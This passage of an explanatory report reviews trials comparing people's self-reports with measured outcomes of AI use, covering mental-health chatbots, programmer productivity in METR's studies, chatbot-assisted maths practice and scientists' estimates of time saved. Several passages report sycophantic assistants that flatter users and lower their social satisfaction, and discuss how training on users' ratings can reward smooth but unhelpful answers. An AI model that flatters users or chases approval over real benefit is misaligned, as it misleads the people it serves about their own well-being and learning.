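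On the first day, people whose assistant had their profile were less willing to take its advice than people whose assistant had no information about them. The published trend implies that this gap had roughly halved by the fifth day, so a company that tested personalisation for only one day would have overestimated users' resistance to it.

### Apps designed to improve well-being

General assistants are not designed as treatments, so it may be unfair to expect them to reduce loneliness or depression. Trials of apps built to do this have had more encouraging results.

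*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as journaling, walking in nature or complimenting someone. The study randomly assigned 486 US students to six weeks of access or to a waiting list. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness also fell faster and their sense of belonging grew. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

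This result may differ from the one for Sam because Flourish directs its users back to other people. Flourish also had an easier comparison, because it was tested against a waiting list, where students know they are missing out, while Sam was tested against another activity. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that demand characteristics could explain some of the benefit. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish, and another owns shares in it. They also tested about a dozen outcomes, and none of the differences in trend would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

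Apps that offer therapy have also done better than a waiting list. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those given Therabot received daily prompts to use it during the first four weeks and kept access for another four. Their symptoms fell more than those of people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a human professional, so in this trial favourable reports accompanied improvement in symptoms.

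In a 12-week trial with distressed university students, anxiety was lower with a conversational AI platform than with group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that the platform's users also gained more in well-being and life satisfaction, and that these gains were still present three months later.

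It is less clear that the therapy design accounts for the benefit. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned people to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by nearly half a standard deviation compared with nothing, with no significant difference between them. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from either. With only 147 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

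*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of 531 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. The team, from Limbic, compared the company's therapy app with a digital workbook that taught the same exercises.

| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
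| Fall in anxiety score (scale 0–21) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Fall in depression score (scale 0–27) | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The app held people's attention far better than the workbook but did not reduce symptoms more. Users also rated it easier to use and more personal. Their ratings of satisfaction and usefulness did not differ significantly between the two, in line with the symptom scores. So whether the ratings would have misled the company depends on which question it asked users.

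Early ratings can help predict who will improve. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of a mental health chatbot for up to a year. Those who reported a good working relationship with it early on tended to do better. The study had no control group, so some users may have recovered without the chatbot's help but credited it as they improved.

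### No benefit is different from harm

Most results for general assistants don't show that they harm users, although headlines can give that impression when a trial finds no benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warm version was very unlikely to be much better or worse for emotional health, on average, than four weeks with a cold one (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). UBC's researchers stress that their study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

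Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group was better off and the emotional group was no worse off. This suggests that people in the emotional group could have spent the time better, although the comparison with the single-conversation group was not randomized.

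Individual stories can't settle whether a chatbot's advice harms users either. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 6–8% of people in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up. Any of them could have convincingly blamed the chatbot, but the rate was about the same among people who got advice as among those who chatted about hobbies.

But trials of this size can miss rare, serious harms. If an assistant seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users would have only an 18% chance of including one such case. These trials also excluded or protected many of the people at greatest risk. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

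The clearest sign of harm to users on average is the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found among users of sycophantic assistants. The effect was small and appeared on one measure after three weeks. Nobody yet knows whether it would grow or fade over a year.

### The later answers are self-reports too

These trials measure nearly all of their lasting outcomes with questionnaires, so a sceptic could say that they replace one biased self-report with another. Participants who want to please a researcher can do so in week four as easily as on the first day.

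But the later questions, like the symptom questionnaires used in therapy, are mostly about the user's life, so they don't require anyone to criticise the helper. Comparing randomly assigned groups also cancels any bias that affects both equally. Politeness would normally make a chatbot look helpful, so it is a poor explanation for trials that found no benefit. It better explains positive results when the comparison group was on a waiting list, as with Flourish.

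Random assignment doesn't help if the assistant changes how people answer. Suppose a sycophantic assistant raises a woman's expectations of her friends, who treat her exactly as before. Her rating of her social life will fall. That may be a real loss, since she enjoys her friends less, but it doesn't mean they have become worse friends.

Records of behaviour provide a partial check on self-report. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people whose assistant remembered earlier chats did not report revealing more about themselves than other participants did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 for people whose assistant had no memory. Behaviour is not always easier to interpret than self-report, though, since a user may say goodbye to an assistant out of attachment or politeness.

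### Whose verdict should count

A second objection is moral. If a user says a conversation was worth having, it may be paternalistic for a company or researcher to overrule them because a loneliness score did not change. Adults are free to spend an evening on things that do nothing for their long-term health.

One of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments strengthens this objection. They let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants without labels, then asked which one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, but they more often said it understood them best. Many may simply have wanted comfort, and they do not seem to have mistaken it for good advice.

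One reply is that the later answer is also the user's own. If someone enjoys a chat on Monday and regrets it a month later, a company that trains only on Monday's answer has favored the first judgment over the second. Respecting people's choices also normally includes telling them the likely consequences, but the participants chose after three short exchanges with each assistant, without knowing how three weeks of use might affect their satisfaction with their friends.

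This reply applies only where there is something to regret. If a chat makes someone feel better for an hour and has no lasting effect, that hour still counts in its favour. A trial that finds no lasting benefit is therefore no reason for a company to withdraw the chat, though it is a reason not to advertise the chat as a cure for loneliness. Even where users do have regrets, their later judgment isn't automatically wiser, since people forget how much an evening's comfort meant to them at the time.

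Average results are also a weak guide to what any one person should do. When group averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, many users of a sycophantic assistant are still more satisfied with their social lives than many users of a neutral one. In the choice experiment, 45.4% of people preferred one of the other two assistants, so a company that made sycophancy the default would also override their wishes.

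Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, because a majority chose the sycophantic assistant even after trying the alternatives. They want developers to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves. A less intrusive option is to warn users about what the trials found and let them choose. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether such warnings change people's preferences. If most people still chose the sycophantic assistant after reading a warning, the case for overruling them would be weaker.

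## Felt productivity and learning against measured results

Researchers can't measure loneliness or satisfaction without asking people, so even the trials that followed assistant users for weeks relied mostly on questionnaires. But in programming and schoolwork, researchers can time a task or mark an exam, then compare the result with how well people thought they did.

### Programmers who felt faster

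*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared felt and measured productivity for 16 programmers. They maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average.

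A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of early 2025. The table converts the results into the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
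| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

After many hours of using the tools, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. The error in their estimates is more certain than the size of the slowdown. For work that would take 100 minutes without AI, the confidence interval for the measured time with AI runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown may have been tiny. But even at 102 minutes, their final estimate of 80 minutes would have been 22 minutes too low.

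The measured times are also a kind of self-report, because the programmers logged their own hours, usually while recording their screens. But logging how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken without AI. Under-logging would also cancel out if it was the same with and without AI.

The programmers were free to ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help, but they used it in about 84% of the permitted tasks that the researchers checked on screen recordings. Becker and colleagues also report that many kept using Cursor. A company that judged the tool by continued use would have reached the same wrong conclusion as one that asked programmers for their opinions.

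The study found the slowdown among experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well. The researchers warn that the same tools might have saved time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### A follow-up that programmers avoided

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

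METR considers these figures unreliable because a growing number of programmers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In addition, people who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

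Measured time savings can be too low if programmers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves five minutes on six of them and 50 minutes on the other four. If the programmer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 5%, but the saving across all ten is 23%.

METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of researchers there. The estimate assumes that each line is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

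So a programmer who feels faster today may well be right, but the feeling is weak evidence by itself, because the programmers in the first study felt faster while working more slowly. The feeling also makes AI's effect on speed harder to measure, since the people most convinced that AI helps them are the least willing to work without it for comparison.

### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

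In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) used a mathematics exam to measure learning. They gave some of nearly 1,000 high school students one of two chatbots based on GPT-4. GPT Base resembled ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey, students listened to a lesson, practised with a chatbot or with their textbook and notes, and then took an exam on similar problems without any help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. In the table, the textbook group's average score is set to 100.

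| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 100 | 148 | 227 |
| Exam score without help | 100 | 83 | About 100 |
| What chatbot users believed | – | They had learned as much as their peers | They had done better than their peers |

Most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time, and many copied it without understanding it. Current models would make far fewer mistakes, which would raise the practice scores, but a student who copies a correct answer still hasn't practised solving the problem.

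Both groups of chatbot users were too optimistic, but their beliefs ranked the two chatbots correctly. A company choosing between them by asking students might therefore have picked the better one. But a school using the same answers to decide whether to replace textbook practice with GPT Base would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot did no harm.

The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured what students could do soon after practising, not what they remembered months later. The trial also covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still a novelty.

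### A smooth lecture

Students also misjudge their learning without AI. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching 149 Harvard physics students. In one class, a randomly chosen half of the students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The other half watched an instructor solve the same problems in a polished lecture. The two halves swapped methods for the next class, on a different topic.

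At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials. Students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class than after the lecture, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. If both measures follow a bell curve, a random student from the active class would outscore a random student from the lecture about 63% of the time, but would report learning less about 65% of the time.

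Results from other studies are mixed on how general this is. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* also found that fewer students felt they had learned a great deal in classes with a lot of group work (67.5%) than in lecture-based classes (77%). But in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active session. So harder work doesn't always feel less useful, at least to people who have already spent years studying.

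### Why ease misleads

All of these errors could occur without politeness or flattery. To judge how much time AI had saved, the programmers had to imagine doing the same task without it. The mothers in Melbourne likewise could not see how they would have fared without a debriefing. People who can't compare the two outcomes seem to rely partly on how easy the work felt.

How easy work feels is a poor guide to how long it takes, because some slow activities take little effort. In the screen recordings, programmers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort with AI. This could explain why they felt faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that programmers were trading speed for ease.

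In learning, a feeling of ease can mislead, because effort is part of what produces the learning. Students who struggle with a problem become painfully aware that they don't understand it, while students listening to a clear lecture don't notice the gap. Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 students, of whom 15 found the active classes disjointed and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who rated the instructor as more effective, by which they mostly meant clear and well organised, also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers accounted for that rating, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned.

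Beginners also have trouble recognising a wrong solution, because this requires the knowledge they would need to solve the problem themselves. A thumbs-up from someone learning physics may therefore reward an assistant for a smooth explanation that taught them little. Training on such ratings could favour smooth explanations over useful exercises, even if the assistant never praised the student or agreed with a mistake.

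Telling people about the problem may help. At the start of another course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk on why active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved. Some may have been repeating what the instructor hoped to hear, and the survey did not measure whether they had become better judges of their own learning.

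### Estimates that held up

The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. If times follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 72% of tasks with above-average forecasts would take longer than average.

This accuracy is compatible with their error about AI, because a mistake that affects every estimate in the same way doesn't lower the correlation. If a programmer forecasts 40, 80 and 120 minutes for tasks that take 60, 120 and 180, the correlation is perfect, though every forecast is a third too low.

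Experience probably explains the difference. The programmers had finished many similar tasks and seen how long each took, but they had rarely, if ever, done the same task both with and without AI, so they had little chance to check their sense of the time saved.

Knowledge of the subject may also improve self-estimates. In the Harvard classes, students' sense of how much they had learned predicted test scores better among those who started with more knowledge of physics. However, Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high-achieving students in the Turkish trial were too optimistic about their learning with AI, and the medical students' view of the active session did not depend on their earlier grades. Expertise does not guarantee accurate self-estimates, since the programmers' estimates were wrong even though they were experts in their own projects.

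### Seven hours a week

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues report in *AI in Science* (2026) that AI saves scientists an average of nearly seven hours a week. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech produced the study, which includes a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. According to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the average covers only scientists who reported a net saving. Including everyone else would lower it.

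In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. If their estimates don't already allow for this, someone who estimates a saving of seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking saves five and a quarter.

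*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 US adults in which a third of workers said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of the hours saved, so the total depends heavily on whether this small group estimated correctly.

All these figures depend on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. A scientist who spends 28 hours on tasks with AI and believes they would have taken 35 without it would report saving seven hours, or 20%, the same percentage the programmers gave. If AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer, as it did for those programmers, the work would have taken about 23.5 hours without it, and the scientist would have lost about four and a half hours.

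Tools have improved so much since early 2025 that such a loss is unlikely to be typical now, and the true saving could exceed seven hours. But the survey can't establish the true figure. METR (2026), which uses surveys itself, calls them flawed but useful, and says their most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions.

Testing the scientists' estimate would require an experiment. Researchers could define a set of tasks in advance, such as analysing a dataset or reviewing the literature on a question, and randomly decide which ones each scientist does with AI. They would have to time the work, including any checking and corrections, and have experts grade the results without knowing which ones involved AI. If the scientists' tasks vary in length about as much as the programmers' did, roughly 120 tasks with AI and 120 without would give an 80% chance of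 detecting a true time saving of 20%.

Recruiting scientists might be harder, because nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day and many might refuse to work without it, as the programmers did. METR suggests short, intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. With fixed tasks, participants can't hold back the ones they expect AI to help with most.

Timing individual tasks would still not show whether scientists discover more. They put most of the time they save back into research, so their working hours may not change, and 41% say their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown. To measure the effect on science as a whole, researchers would have to give some laboratories more access to AI than others and count the findings that hold up a year or two later. If they also asked the scientists each month how much time AI was saving them, they could check whether the laboratories that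 reported saving the most time produced more of these findings.
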